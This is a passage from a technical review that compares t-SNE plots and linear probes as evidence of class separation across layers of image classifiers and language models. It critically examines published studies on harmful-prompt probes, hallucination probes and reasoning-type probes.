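Most of the cases compared so far were constructed. Trained image networks are a harder test, because nobody knows in advance how their layers arrange the classes. Researchers have studied these networks with layer-by-layer probes, t-SNE plots, or both. The plots and probes often show the same classes as hard to tell apart, but less often show the classes becoming separable at the same layer.

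### Probe error falls with depth

Alain and Bengio gave linear probes their name in 2016. Their probe multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each class, and converts the results into class probabilities. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a second-best solution. A difference between two layers' probe results is therefore unlikely to come from bad luck in fitting.

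They first tried probes on a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) and two ordinary ones. They put a probe before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step. In the trained network, each probe had a lower test error than the one before it, with one small exception at the weighted sums of the first ordinary layer. Weighted sums alone cannot make inseparable classes linearly separable, so a probe there could improve little on the previous one.

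A much larger test used ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Its layers produce stacks of small images called channels. Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into a single number, which kept the probes to a manageable size. The errors on held-out photographs were:

| Position in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error, block by block |
|---|---|---|
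| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 256 | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| Blocks 4 to 7 | 512 | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 41%, 39%, 31% |

Deeper blocks have more channels, which gives their probes more features to use, but this can't explain all of the drop in error. Between blocks 8 and 13, the error falls by 26 percentage points while the number of channels stays at 1,024. The error rises only once, by one point at block 8, where the number of channels doubles.

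Pooling limits what we can learn from the table about the early blocks. A pooled channel records how strongly a filter responded to the photograph but not where, so a probe cannot use the position of an edge or a patch of colour. If the input was pooled in the same way, its probe received only three numbers per photograph, one for each colour channel, and the 99% error is very weak evidence about how separable the raw pixels are.

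For Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, Alain and Bengio used a different shortcut and trained each probe on 1,000 randomly chosen features from its layer. Error again fell almost steadily with depth. But layers ranged from about 4,000 features to 426,320, so the share sampled ranged from a quarter to about 0.2%. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that this favours the small layers and that they found no simple way to make the comparison fair. The bias matters less than it might because 13 of the 17 probes were in layers with more than 100,000 features.

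The steady improvement surprised the researchers, because training pushes only the last layer towards linear separability. Any separability in the middle layers is a by-product, and they did not explain why it grows so regularly.

### Probes and plots on the same layers

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, applied both methods to two image classifiers. The first, a 15-layer VGG network, sorts the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats, dogs, cars and trucks. The layers they examined are numbered from 2 to 60 because the numbering also counts auxiliary steps. At each of these layers, they trained a linear probe on 10,000 training images. For the plots, they reduced the activations to 50 principal components and then ran t-SNE, using the same random seed each time to make the plots easier to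 compare. The output layer has only ten values, so it needed no reduction.

| Layer | Linear probe | t-SNE plot |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | test accuracy still rising | no separate groups |
| 18 | 100% on training images, test accuracy still rising | no separate groups |
| 30 | test accuracy close to its final level | groups begin to form, with much overlap |
| 56 | little further improvement | cats and dogs still connected |
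| 60 (output) | little further improvement | ten well-separated clusters, narrow and bent |

At layer 18, the probe separates the training images without error, while the t-SNE plot shows no groups. But perfect accuracy on 10,000 training images is weak evidence of class separation in a layer with more than 10,000 units, and convolutional layers are often much wider. For example, 64 filters that each produce a 32 by 32 channel give 65,536 units. Accuracy on test images is the fairer comparison, and it kept rising until layer 30. The results at layer 18 therefore do not show that t-SNE missed a separation that was already complete.

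The disagreement between the plots and the probes after layer 30 is more informative. The probes' test accuracy barely improved from there on, so a linear classifier could already use nearly all the class information available to it at the end. The plots, however, changed from overlapping groups to ten distinct clusters. An analyst would say the classes emerge near the output if they went by the plots, but about halfway through if they went by the probes. Doimo found the same order in ResNet152.

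Hoyt and Owen also looked at the activations along the direction in which each class's own images vary most. At layer 30, trucks tended to have positive values along the car direction. By layer 46 their values were negative, and the clouds of cars and trucks pointed more than 90 degrees apart. The network was evidently still moving these two similar classes apart, although a probe could by then distinguish the classes almost as well as it ever would.

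These clouds were long and thin, stretching outwards from a shared core like comet tails. Hoyt and Owen had expected something closer to neural collapse, in which each class shrinks to a tight ball late in training and the balls are evenly spaced. In clouds of this shape, two images of the same class can be far apart, one at the tip and one near the core, while images of different classes lie close together near the core. Average distances would then understate how well a flat boundary can divide the classes.

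The plots correctly showed which classes were difficult. Cats and dogs stayed connected longest, and the network confused them more than any other pair in its final answers. It classified 93.6% of 10,000 test images correctly, and about a quarter of its 641 errors were cats taken for dogs or dogs taken for cats. In the plot of the output layer, the two clusters are well apart, but some cats that the network confidently classified as dogs sit at one end of the dog cluster. The white space in that plot therefore reflects the network's confidence rather than its accuracy.

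### Clothing classes that separate at different depths

The second network in Hoyt and Owen was a ResNet-50 with training on ImageNet behind it, which they used on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They examined the outputs of its 16 blocks, at layers 17 to 173, and plotted only held-out images. The plots separate the classes at very different depths:

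| Classes | When they separate on the t-SNE plots |
|---|---|
| Trousers and, less clearly, bags | already apart from the rest at layer 17 |
| Sandals | apart from other footwear by layer 69 |
| Sneakers and ankle boots | apart from each other by layer 101 |
| T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts | only towards the end, at layer 173 |

This order matches the network's mistakes. The network classified 92% of the test images correctly, and 83% of its errors were confusions among the five kinds of upper-body clothing that separated last. A plot of a middle layer would have been a good guide to where the errors would occur.

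The early separation is partly due to the network's training history. The CIFAR-10 network started training from random weights, and its plots showed no class separation at layers 14 and 18. The clothing network had already learned general image features from ImageNet, and its probe accuracy did not climb rapidly early on as the CIFAR-10 network's did. Comparing layer 17 across the two networks would mean very little.

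Some classes also contained subgroups without labels of their own. Up to layer 49, bags formed two clusters far apart on the plot. One held purses, whose handles stand well above the bag, and the other held clutches without straps and satchels with straps close to the body. The clusters had joined by layer 91 and looked like one by about layer 163 or 173. Training did not reward the network for telling the two kinds apart, so later layers plausibly treated them more and more alike.

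However, the single island exaggerates how much of the distinction was lost. When Hoyt and Owen projected the bags onto their class axis, the histogram had two distinct humps by layer 27. By the last block the humps nearly touched, but the pictures at the two ends of the axis still showed very different kinds of bag. A probe trained on hand-labelled purses and clutches would show how much information remained. Without one, the plots and histograms support the claim that the separation weakened, but not that the network had "forgotten" the difference.

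The t-SNE plots of sandals did not show two clear groups, but histograms along a single direction had two humps in the middle layers, with flat sandals at one end and high heels at the other. Two humps along one line are weak evidence by themselves, as Boutin and Bradford's work on random projections showed, and the two ends of any ranking are likely to differ somewhat. The sandal result is more convincing because trousers, which Hoyt and Owen ranked in the same way, had no second hump and no striking difference between the ends.

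### Plots of the last hidden layer and the network's own answers

The last step of a classification network is usually a linear classifier on the last hidden layer. The network's accuracy is therefore much like probe accuracy for that layer, except that the linear classifier and the layer were trained together. One can compare a t-SNE plot of the layer's activations with this classifier without training a separate probe.

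Rauber and colleagues printed both accuracy and a measure of class separation with many of their plots. Each plot showed 2,000 images. The separation measure, which they call the neighbourhood hit, is the share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the plot that belong to the same class as the point. The accuracy in the table is for the plotted images, except in the two rows for house-number test images, where it is for the full test set.

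| Network and images | Neighbourhood hit | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits, test | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Convolutional, house numbers, training | 93.8% | 99.9% |
| Convolutional, house numbers, test | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| Fully connected, house numbers, training | 71.4% | 81.7% |
| Fully connected, house numbers, test | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, test | 53.4% | 78.7% |

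The two columns broadly rise and fall together, but the gap between them grows as the neighbourhood hit falls, from less than one point in the first row to 25 in the last. The CIFAR-10 plot looks much worse than the house-number plot above it, yet the network's final linear step does slightly better on CIFAR-10.

Part of this gap comes from the measure. If every point had three neighbours from its own class and one from each of three other classes, the neighbourhood hit would be 50%, but a vote among the neighbours would classify every point correctly. Neighbourhood hit therefore does not measure accuracy, so the last row does not show that t-SNE lost 25 points of accuracy.

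For house numbers, Rauber and colleagues also compared stages of one fully connected network. The neighbourhood hit of the last hidden layer rose from 21% before training to 67% afterwards. The first hidden layer of the trained network reached 53%. These plots match the usual finding from probes that classes become easier to separate after training and in deeper layers.

Because cluster positions vary between t-SNE runs, the researchers tried to make points easier to follow from layer to layer by starting every layer's run from the same arrangement, computed for the first hidden layer. Starting each run from the previous layer's finished plot worked badly, because later layers then began from an arrangement that earlier runs had already improved, and could look better for that reason alone. With the common start, the clusters of handwritten digits hardly moved through the four hidden layers,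 and few images changed clusters. The first layer had already achieved most of the separation, and the later layers mainly tightened the clusters.

The plots also led to a practical improvement. Each digit had formed two clusters, one of dark house numbers and one of light. Rauber and colleagues reasoned that the network was needlessly learning this distinction, so they replaced the photographs with images of their edges, in which dark and light numbers look alike. After retraining, the double clusters disappeared. The neighbourhood hit rose by 9.1 points and the accuracy by 4.0 points in the fully connected network, and by 1.4 and 0.65 points in the convolutional network, which had less room for improvement. This is good evidence that the pairs of clusters reflected a real feature of the data, since a change based on t-SNE artefacts would not have helped.

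### When visible separation predicts accuracy

In *Projections as Visual Aids for Classification System Design*, three of the same four researchers (Rauber, Falcão and Telea, 2017) then asked directly whether a t-SNE plot can predict how well a classifier will do before anyone builds it. They used tables of hand-designed or artificial features instead of network activations, but the geometric question is the same. They set aside a third of each dataset for testing, plotted the training and test parts separately, and trained three kinds of classifier on the full features: nearest neighbours, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), and a support vector machine that could draw curved boundaries.

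The experiments used four datasets. Corel has 1,000 photographs in ten classes, and Madelon is an artificial two-class set in which only 20 of the 500 features carry information. The third dataset contains images of benign and malignant skin lesions, and the fourth contains microscope images of six kinds of parasite mixed with harmless impurities. Each dataset also had a modified version, made either by selecting a few features or by removing the impurities. The table gives the neighbourhood hit on the test plot and the best reported test accuracy for each case.

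| Data | Neighbourhood hit | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corel, 10 features chosen to detect dinosaurs | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Madelon, all 500 features | 51.0% | 66.2% |
| Skin lesions, all 369 features | 62.4% | 77.7% |
| Skin lesions, 20 chosen features | 62.6% | 77.7% |
| Parasites with impurities | 68.5% | 92.7% |
| Madelon, 20 chosen features | 74.2% | 88.9% |
| Parasites without impurities | 82.3% | 94.6% |
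| Corel, all 150 features | 82.7% | 91.8% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is roughly 0.87, where 1 would mean exactly the same order, and this is about the best case one can make for reading plots. However, it is based on only eight rows from four datasets, which differ in their numbers of classes and chance levels, and these differences affect both columns. For skin lesions, where 64% of the images are benign, random placement would give a neighbourhood hit of about 54%, only a little below the 62% in the table.

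The plots also showed how separable individual classes were. With the ten features chosen to detect dinosaurs, the dinosaurs formed a distinct cluster while the other classes were mixed together. A classifier labelled only 35% of the photographs correctly across all ten classes, but it distinguished dinosaurs from everything else with 99.7% accuracy. Misclassified images also tended to lie where the colours in a plot mixed.

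The skin-lesion results show why such plots need held-out data. Selecting the 20 most useful features raised the neighbourhood hit from 65% to 72% on the training images, because the selection used those images' labels. On the test images, the neighbourhood hit stayed at about 62%, and the best accuracy did not change either.

For parasites, the plot made the classes look harder to separate than they were. Impurities were scattered over nearly the whole plot, which suggested that a classifier would confuse them with every other class, yet the support vector machine classified 92.7% of the test images correctly. When Rauber and colleagues removed the impurities, the plot became much clearer, but the support vector machine's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. The nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy rose by seven, from 82.3% to 89.5%. These results are consistent with the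 plot mainly reflecting neighbourhoods, which would make it a better predictor of performance for methods that rely on neighbourhoods than for methods that can find a boundary in other ways.

They also built a ten-dimensional version of the two parallel lines. A linear support vector machine classified every test point correctly, but the t-SNE plot showed no separation, and nearest neighbours scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

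In both studies, the researchers conclude that visible separation between classes is stronger evidence than visible mixing. In their experiments, classes that looked clearly separate were easy to classify, but classes that looked mixed were sometimes hard to classify and sometimes easy. Clear islands make a good nearest-neighbour classifier likely, but the classes may still not be linearly separable, as the exclusive-or layout shows.

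### Which of two representations is more separable?

Comparing layers means comparing different representations of the same images. The correlation across datasets does not directly show whether plots are reliable for this, because easy datasets tend to look easy by any measure. *Linking data separation, visual separation, and classifier performance using pseudo-labeling* (Benato, Falcão and Telea, 2023) is more directly relevant because it measures class separation for two representations of the same parasite images, both in the full space and on the plot.

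Benato and colleagues used only 1% of the images in each dataset, between 17 and 95 images, as labelled training data. They used another 69% as unlabelled training data and the remaining 30% as the test set. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, to describe each image with 512 numbers, using two methods. SimCLR, which uses no labels, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give the copies similar descriptions and different images different descriptions. SupCon trains the network to give images of the same class similar descriptions and images of different classes different descriptions. This requires labels, so SupCon used only the labelled 1% for training.

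They measured separation in the full space by fitting a linear support vector machine to the labelled 1% and scoring it on the test images, which amounts to probe accuracy with very few examples. To measure separation on the plot, they ran t-SNE on the training images and spread the few labels to the unlabelled points. Each point took the label of the labelled point it could reach by a path of the shortest steps, so labels spread easily within a cluster but rarely between clusters. The score is the share of spread labels that were correct.

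The table shows averages over three random splits when both networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Each cell lists SimCLR first and SupCon second.

| Images | Commonest class | Linear classifier, 512 dimensions | Labels spread on the t-SNE plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm eggs, 8 species | 21% | 90.3% / 79.0% | 79.5% / 95.2% |
| Protozoan cysts, 6 species | 39% | 77.2% / 67.6% | 56.9% / 70.7% |
| Worm larvae and impurities | 87% | 95.0% / 95.3% | 95.9% / 94.6% |
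| Worm eggs and impurities | 67% | 75.9% / 76.1% | 72.0% / 75.2% |
| Protozoan cysts and impurities | 60% | 67.5% / 62.9% | 67.1% / 57.7% |

Benato and colleagues conclude that separation in the data, separation on the plot and classifier performance are strongly correlated. They don't give a coefficient, but their averages yield one of about 0.69 between separation in the data and separation on the plot. This covers all 20 combinations of dataset, method and starting weights, including networks trained from scratch.

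Within a dataset, the linear classifier and the plot give different results for which representation is more separable in eight of the ten comparisons (five with prior training and five without). For the eggs without impurities, SimCLR scores 11 points higher than SupCon with the linear classifier but 16 points lower in the plot. The correlation of 0.69 thus comes from differences between datasets, such as larvae being easier than cysts, and does not support using plots to rank representations of the same images.

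The two rankings mostly disagreed, which is a problem for an analyst who wants to choose a layer from a plot. However, these results do not establish that plots reverse such rankings. Some of the differences are below one point, and the results varied a lot between the three splits, with standard deviations of up to 18 points. One measure also used test images, while the other used unlabelled training images.

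The egg images also give a real example where embedding accuracy exceeds probe accuracy. With SupCon and 17 labelled images, the linear classifier was 79% accurate in 512 dimensions, while labels spread on the plot were 95% correct. The plot had an advantage because it also used more than 1,200 unlabelled images, and more labels would probably have narrowed the gap.

In the last step, Benato and colleagues trained a new VGG-16 image network on the labels they had spread and compared it with one trained only on the labelled 1%. The table shows the best result with ImageNet training among SimCLR, SupCon and the two combined.

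| Images | Best label accuracy on the plot | VGG-16, labelled 1% only | VGG-16, spread labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm eggs, 8 species | 95.2% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| Protozoan cysts, 6 species | 70.7% | 75.7% | 85.7% |
| Worm larvae and impurities | 95.9% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| Worm eggs and impurities | 78.0% | 86.2% | 80.6% |
| Protozoan cysts and impurities | 70.5% | 85.1% | 73.7% |

The spread labels helped in the first three datasets and hurt in the last two, where the plots mixed impurities with parasites. This design builds in some of the link between plot and classifier, because a network trained on wrong labels usually makes more mistakes. The link therefore shows that clear islands are useful for labelling images with little effort, but not that they measure class separability in a layer.

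The last two rows are also the study's clearest example of classes that look mixed in a plot although the task is manageable. For cysts and impurities, at most 71% of the labels spread correctly in any plot, yet a VGG-16 with only 95 labelled images classified 85% of the test images correctly. The VGG-16 used its own features, so its accuracy does not prove that the plotted representation separated the classes. But the mixed plots did not mean that the images were hard to tell apart.

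### Classifiers trained on t-SNE coordinates

Fitting a linear classifier to the two t-SNE coordinates is a more direct way to score them than spreading labels over the plot. *Identification of Antioxidant Proteins With Deep Learning From Sequence Information* (2018) did this with the activations of one layer. Its data are protein sequences instead of images, but its procedure is nearly the one an analyst would use to measure embedding accuracy, with a support vector machine in place of LDA.

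The study describes each of 1,801 proteins by 800 numbers, which record how often pairs of amino acids occur next to each other or one place apart. A network compresses these numbers in several steps and then learns to recognise the 250 proteins that are antioxidants. In t-SNE plots of successive layers, the two classes are mixed after the first compression step, then gradually separate until they are almost completely apart in a later layer with 50 units. The study reduces that layer's activations to two dimensions with t-SNE and fits a linear support vector machine to them. It reports 97.05% accuracy, 81.3% sensitivity (the share of antioxidants found) and an F1 score of 0.884 in ten-fold cross-validation.

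Calling every protein "not an antioxidant" would be 86% accurate, so the F1 score and the sensitivity are more informative than the accuracy. The study also reports a Matthews correlation coefficient, another measure suited to unequal classes, of 0.741, but the other figures imply about 0.87.

The larger problem is that the network learned from the labels of all 1,801 proteins before cross-validation began. Each round of cross-validation held back a tenth of the proteins from the support vector machine, but their positions on the plot already depended on their labels. A network that had memorised part of its training data would produce well-separated clusters and a high score in this test, even if it did badly on new proteins. The 97% therefore measures how well the layer separates its own training examples. To estimate accuracy on new proteins, one would have to retrain the network for each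 of the ten rounds without the proteins held back in that round.

t-SNE itself does not use labels, so an analyst can easily overlook this leak. A score on t-SNE coordinates needs inputs that are new to the network as well as to the classifier.

Other researchers test separability in the layer as well as plotting it. Wilson, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Riemannian Networks for end-to-end EEG decoding*, did both at successive stages of a network that classifies recordings of brain activity. Its layers hold covariance matrices, which describe how the signals from different electrodes vary together. These matrices lie on a curved surface within the space of all matrices, so one can measure the distance between two of them in a straight line or along the surface. Wilson and colleagues examined separability in both geometries. t-SNE usually starts from straight-line distances,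 and for these matrices that choice can affect which points count as neighbours.

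## Measurements on language models

With text, the words alone often reveal the class. A program that only counts words may separate harmful requests from harmless ones without a language model. Plots and probes can both pick up such cues, so both can show separate classes at a layer and still be misleading.

### Three traits of sentences in BERT and GPT-2

Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, tested whether t-SNE plots show what a classifier can find in a language model. They used two early 12-layer models, BERT and GPT-2. At each layer, they represented a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, which was either a combination of its tokens' vectors or, in BERT, the vector of a special marker at the start of every sentence.

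Their classifier was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which can learn curved boundaries. As a baseline, they gave it only each sentence's word frequencies, with extra weight for rare words (TF-IDF). The classes were equally common, so guessing would score 50%.

| Trait | Sentences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 461 image captions with an ambiguous verb, 461 other captions | above 50%, but about the same as word frequencies |
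| Complexity | 592 complex and 592 simple English newspaper sentences | above word frequencies at almost every layer |
| Grammaticality | pairs of sentences, one with a mistake, covering 67 kinds of mistake | word frequencies alone were nearly perfect for many kinds |

Given the baseline, the first row does not show that BERT represents ambiguity. Words such as "man" and "woman" were among the strongest signs of an unambiguous caption, and a word counter can use those too. Even the result for complexity is uncertain. The complex sentences averaged about 25 words and the simple ones 14, so the classifier may have measured only length, as Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge.

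The grammar results are more informative for the 7 of 26 kinds of syntactic mistake where word frequencies failed. For these, BERT's accuracy rose steeply from the second or third layer, but GPT-2's did not.

For one kind of mistake, the classifier's accuracy on the marker's vector dropped suddenly at layer 5. The vectors there were unusually short, which makes the classifier harder to train. Separable classes stay separable when all the vectors shrink by the same factor, so a drop like this doesn't necessarily mean that the layer has lost information.

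Some of the t-SNE plots showed no clusters even though the classifier's accuracy was high. One plot showed two clear clusters that were unrelated to the two classes. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore recommend running a probe before looking for clusters.

### Clear clusters with a poor classifier

Bhattacharya and colleagues also argue that a properly trained classifier cannot have low accuracy when the data form clear clusters by class. They reason that classes that form clusters are linearly separable. This is true for two compact clusters, one per class, but not always when a class has several clusters, as the exclusive-or example showed.

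Their own grammar data suggest how such a case could arise in a language model. In one group of tasks, a sentence is acceptable if the determiner and the noun agree in number:

| | sketch | sketches |
|---|---|---|
| **this** | acceptable | unacceptable |
| **these** | unacceptable | acceptable |

Suppose a layer adds one vector for the determiner's number and another for the noun's. The sentences then form four clusters at the corners of a parallelogram, with the acceptable ones at opposite corners. A t-SNE plot could show four well-separated clusters, each containing only one class. But if the four combinations are equally common, a linear probe cannot classify more than about 75% of the sentences correctly. A network with 100 hidden units could learn to classify all four clusters correctly, so the claim fits the classifier that Bhattacharya and colleagues used but fails for a linear one.

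Even a flexible classifier can do badly on clear clusters if it has very few labelled examples. With the worm-egg images, spreading 17 labels over a t-SNE plot labelled the images more accurately than a classifier trained on the same 17 labels. It is safer to claim that if nearly all of a point's neighbours share its class, a nearest-neighbour classifier with enough labels will do well on similar data.

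### Producing clusters by choosing the sentences

Bhattacharya and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that makes clusters appear in a t-SNE plot by leaving out sentences:

1. Find the two sentences, one from each class, whose vectors are farthest apart. These are the seeds.
2. From each class, keep the quarter of the sentences closest to that class's own seed.
3. Also keep the quarter farthest from the other class's seed.
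4. Run t-SNE on the sentences that remain, at most half of the original set.

On the ambiguity data, the classifier was 58% accurate using the marker's vector in BERT's first layer, compared with 66% using word frequencies. A plot of these vectors for all the sentences showed no separation between the classes, but a plot for the selected half showed one cluster for each class.

To see why the algorithm works, suppose two classes are both spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, so nothing distinguishes them. If the first class's seed is at 0 and the second's is at 1, the algorithm keeps the first class's points below 0.25 and the second's above 0.75. A wide gap now separates the two groups, so any reasonable classifier would divide them perfectly.

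The plot therefore shows the selected points accurately, and the error comes from using the labels to select them. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is not a robust way to check for a feature. Their experiment is better evidence against plotting a hand-picked subset than against t-SNE itself, because they note that a random half would not have produced the clusters.

Choosing the method that gives the clearest picture is a milder kind of selection. In *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) tried t-SNE, PCA and a third method on BERT's layers, and presented the PCA plots because they had the most distinct clusters. They checked these clusters with a clustering method in the full space, but took the number of clusters from the plots. They also trained separate probes on each layer, so their conclusions do not depend on the plots alone.

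### What a plot adds to a hallucination probe

Aiersilan tested whether a probe can tell true answers from false ones in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with less precision to save memory. TruthfulQA, the hardest of the four datasets, pairs a correct answer to each question with a plausible wrong one. The probe received the vector of the answer's last token.

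| Model | Best layer for the linear probe | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 of 32 | 0.914 | 82.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 | 0.904 | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 | 0.915 | 80.8% |

The AUROC of 0.914 measures how well the scores rank true answers above false ones, not the share of answers the probe classifies correctly. The scores of the two classes overlap considerably. If they followed bell curves of equal width, this AUROC would put their centres about 1.9 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold would classify about 83% of answers correctly.

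These figures may be slightly too high. Each test set had only about 80 answers, and Aiersilan reports the best of about 30 layers, which favours layers that scored well by chance. This matters little for the claim that the middle layers contain a useful signal, but it makes the exact peak uncertain.

Aiersilan also presents a t-SNE plot of Qwen's layer 19, in which true and false answers form two clusters with a thin margin between them. Aiersilan takes the plot as confirmation that the classes are separate in the layer and that the linear classifier did not create the separation. The held-out score is already good evidence for the second claim.

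t-SNE did not use the labels, so if the colours separate in the plot, truthfulness (or something correlated with it) affects which answers are neighbours. A probe alone cannot show this, because a flat boundary can separate the classes well even when class has little effect on which answers are neighbours. But the plot cannot show that the classes are far apart in the layer, since datasets with very weak clusters can produce the same picture.

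The classes look better separated in the plot than the linear probe's accuracy suggests. The probe misclassified about a fifth of the test answers, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier on the plot would score close to 100% if nearly every answer lay in its own class's cluster. The clusters may be less pure than they look, or the probe may have needed more than its 280 training examples to find a good boundary in 3,584 dimensions. Measuring nearest-neighbour accuracy on the plot and in the full space would help decide between these explanations.

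Aiersilan's other plots are less favourable. In 6 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the distance between the class centres relative to the spread within classes was greatest at block 0, before any layer had processed the text. The two classes overlap heavily in these block 0 plots. Aiersilan attributes the peak at block 0 to the identity of the words rather than to truthfulness.

The signal could be truthfulness itself or some difference in wording between the two kinds of answer, and neither the plot nor the score is enough to tell which. Testing the probe on a different dataset would help, and Aiersilan calls this an important next step.

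### Do harmful prompts separate before reasoning does?

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) draw a much broader conclusion from plots and probes in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They argue that current language models refuse harmful requests because of shallow cues and do not reason about harm, so they propose a training method that teaches models to refuse for good reasons.

Researchers trained a separate linear probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that collects information from earlier tokens. One set of probes distinguished harmful from safe prompts, and another distinguished correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions. They also made t-SNE plots of one head in every layer.

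| | Alignment task | Reasoning task |
|---|---|---|
| First class | harmful prompts from AdvBench and BeaverTails | CommonsenseQA questions with correct answers |
| Second class | ordinary questions from Natural Questions | CommonsenseQA questions with wrong answers |
| Probe accuracy, first 11 layers | nearly 100% | about 50% |
| Probe accuracy, later layers | nearly 100% | rises to over 60% |
| t-SNE plots | classes well separated in all layers | classes much harder to distinguish |

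Hu and colleagues infer that alignment is the easier task and that models can recognise harmful prompts from shallow patterns in the earliest layers. They say the t-SNE plots confirm this.

However, the two tasks differ in their data as well as their difficulty. The harmful and safe prompts come from different datasets, so they also differ in style, topic and grammatical form. The correct and incorrect answers come from one dataset and follow the same introductory words. Harmful and safe prompts could be separable in a layer because one set contains instructions and the other contains factual questions. A fair comparison would use harmful and safe prompts that are as similar to each other as the correct and incorrect answers are. The t-SNE plots have the same problem, since they show the same kind of data with the same labels.

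Hu and colleagues also ran an intervention, which is stronger evidence than the plots. Within the first 11 layers, they switched off the 10% of heads with the highest accuracy on the reasoning task. In Llama-2-7B, the share of correct answers to reasoning questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, while the share of safe responses hardly changed, from 100% to 99.6%. Two other models gave similar results.

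This shows that the damaged models could still avoid unsafe output while doing much worse on reasoning questions. The result is weaker evidence that the selected heads are responsible for reasoning, because nearly all heads in these layers scored close to chance. With 300 test examples, heads that carried no information would often score a few points above 50%, and the top tenth of them would average about 55%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would show whether the selection mattered.

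The safety measure was also close to its maximum before the intervention, so it had little room to rise. A model that answered harmful requests with harmless nonsense would also count as safe. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model recognised the requests as harmful in the same way as before.

### Probes that fail on new datasets

A year before the hallucination and alignment studies, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had shown how misleading near-perfect accuracy on harmful prompts can be. They trained classifiers on the last token's vector in the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each classifier learned from one harmful dataset and one harmless one, and they tested it on held-out prompts from the same datasets and on prompts from new ones. The table shows the share of prompts classified correctly for some of the models:

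| Model | Harmful training data | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
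| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Across all the models, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on new harmful prompts and by 4 to 21 points on new harmless ones. Most of the errors were harmful prompts classified as harmless. The drop did not show up on ordinary held-out data, because those prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts.

Wang and colleagues blame two surface patterns: the typical phrasing of instructions and trigger words. They first trained a naive Bayes classifier on single words and short word sequences, without any language model. It correctly classified 84% to 100% of prompts from the training datasets. This shows that the datasets are easy to tell apart by wording, but it doesn't show that the probes use wording.

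Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the share rose to between 83% and 100% in the cases they tested. The probes' classifications evidently depended on the form of the request.

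Trigger words also affected the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained them, such as "How to kill a Python process".

The separation of harmful prompts in early layers can reflect the style of a dataset. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first layer of three models. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on the training datasets but only 23% to 33% accurate on AdvBench. Probes on the middle and last layers did somewhat better on AdvBench, at 32% to 46%, but still missed most of the harmful prompts.

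On the study's PCA plots, the harmful prompts lay near their harmless copies, while prompts from other datasets formed separate clusters. A plot with only the original harmful and harmless prompts could have looked like evidence for a representation of harm.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each dataset. The failure of the probes therefore does not show that the models cannot recognise harm.

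### When a plot and a probe share the same confound

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems for each of three kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction and abduction (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation, and a UMAP plot likewise showed three cleanly separated clusters.

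The problems for each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark. Those labeled "deductive" were the same ones that came from LogiQA, so neither the probe nor the plot could show whether the layer represented the kind of reasoning or the source of the problem.

To remove the influence of format, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each activation vector from the benchmark, number of answer options and response length, then subtracted the prediction. Probe accuracy fell to chance level, about 33.5%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

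This conclusion goes too far. Each class comes from a single benchmark, so subtracting the benchmark's effect gives all three classes nearly the same mean. A linear probe would then do badly even if the layer represented kinds of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may remove genuine signal. These data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but problems of all three kinds in one common format could.

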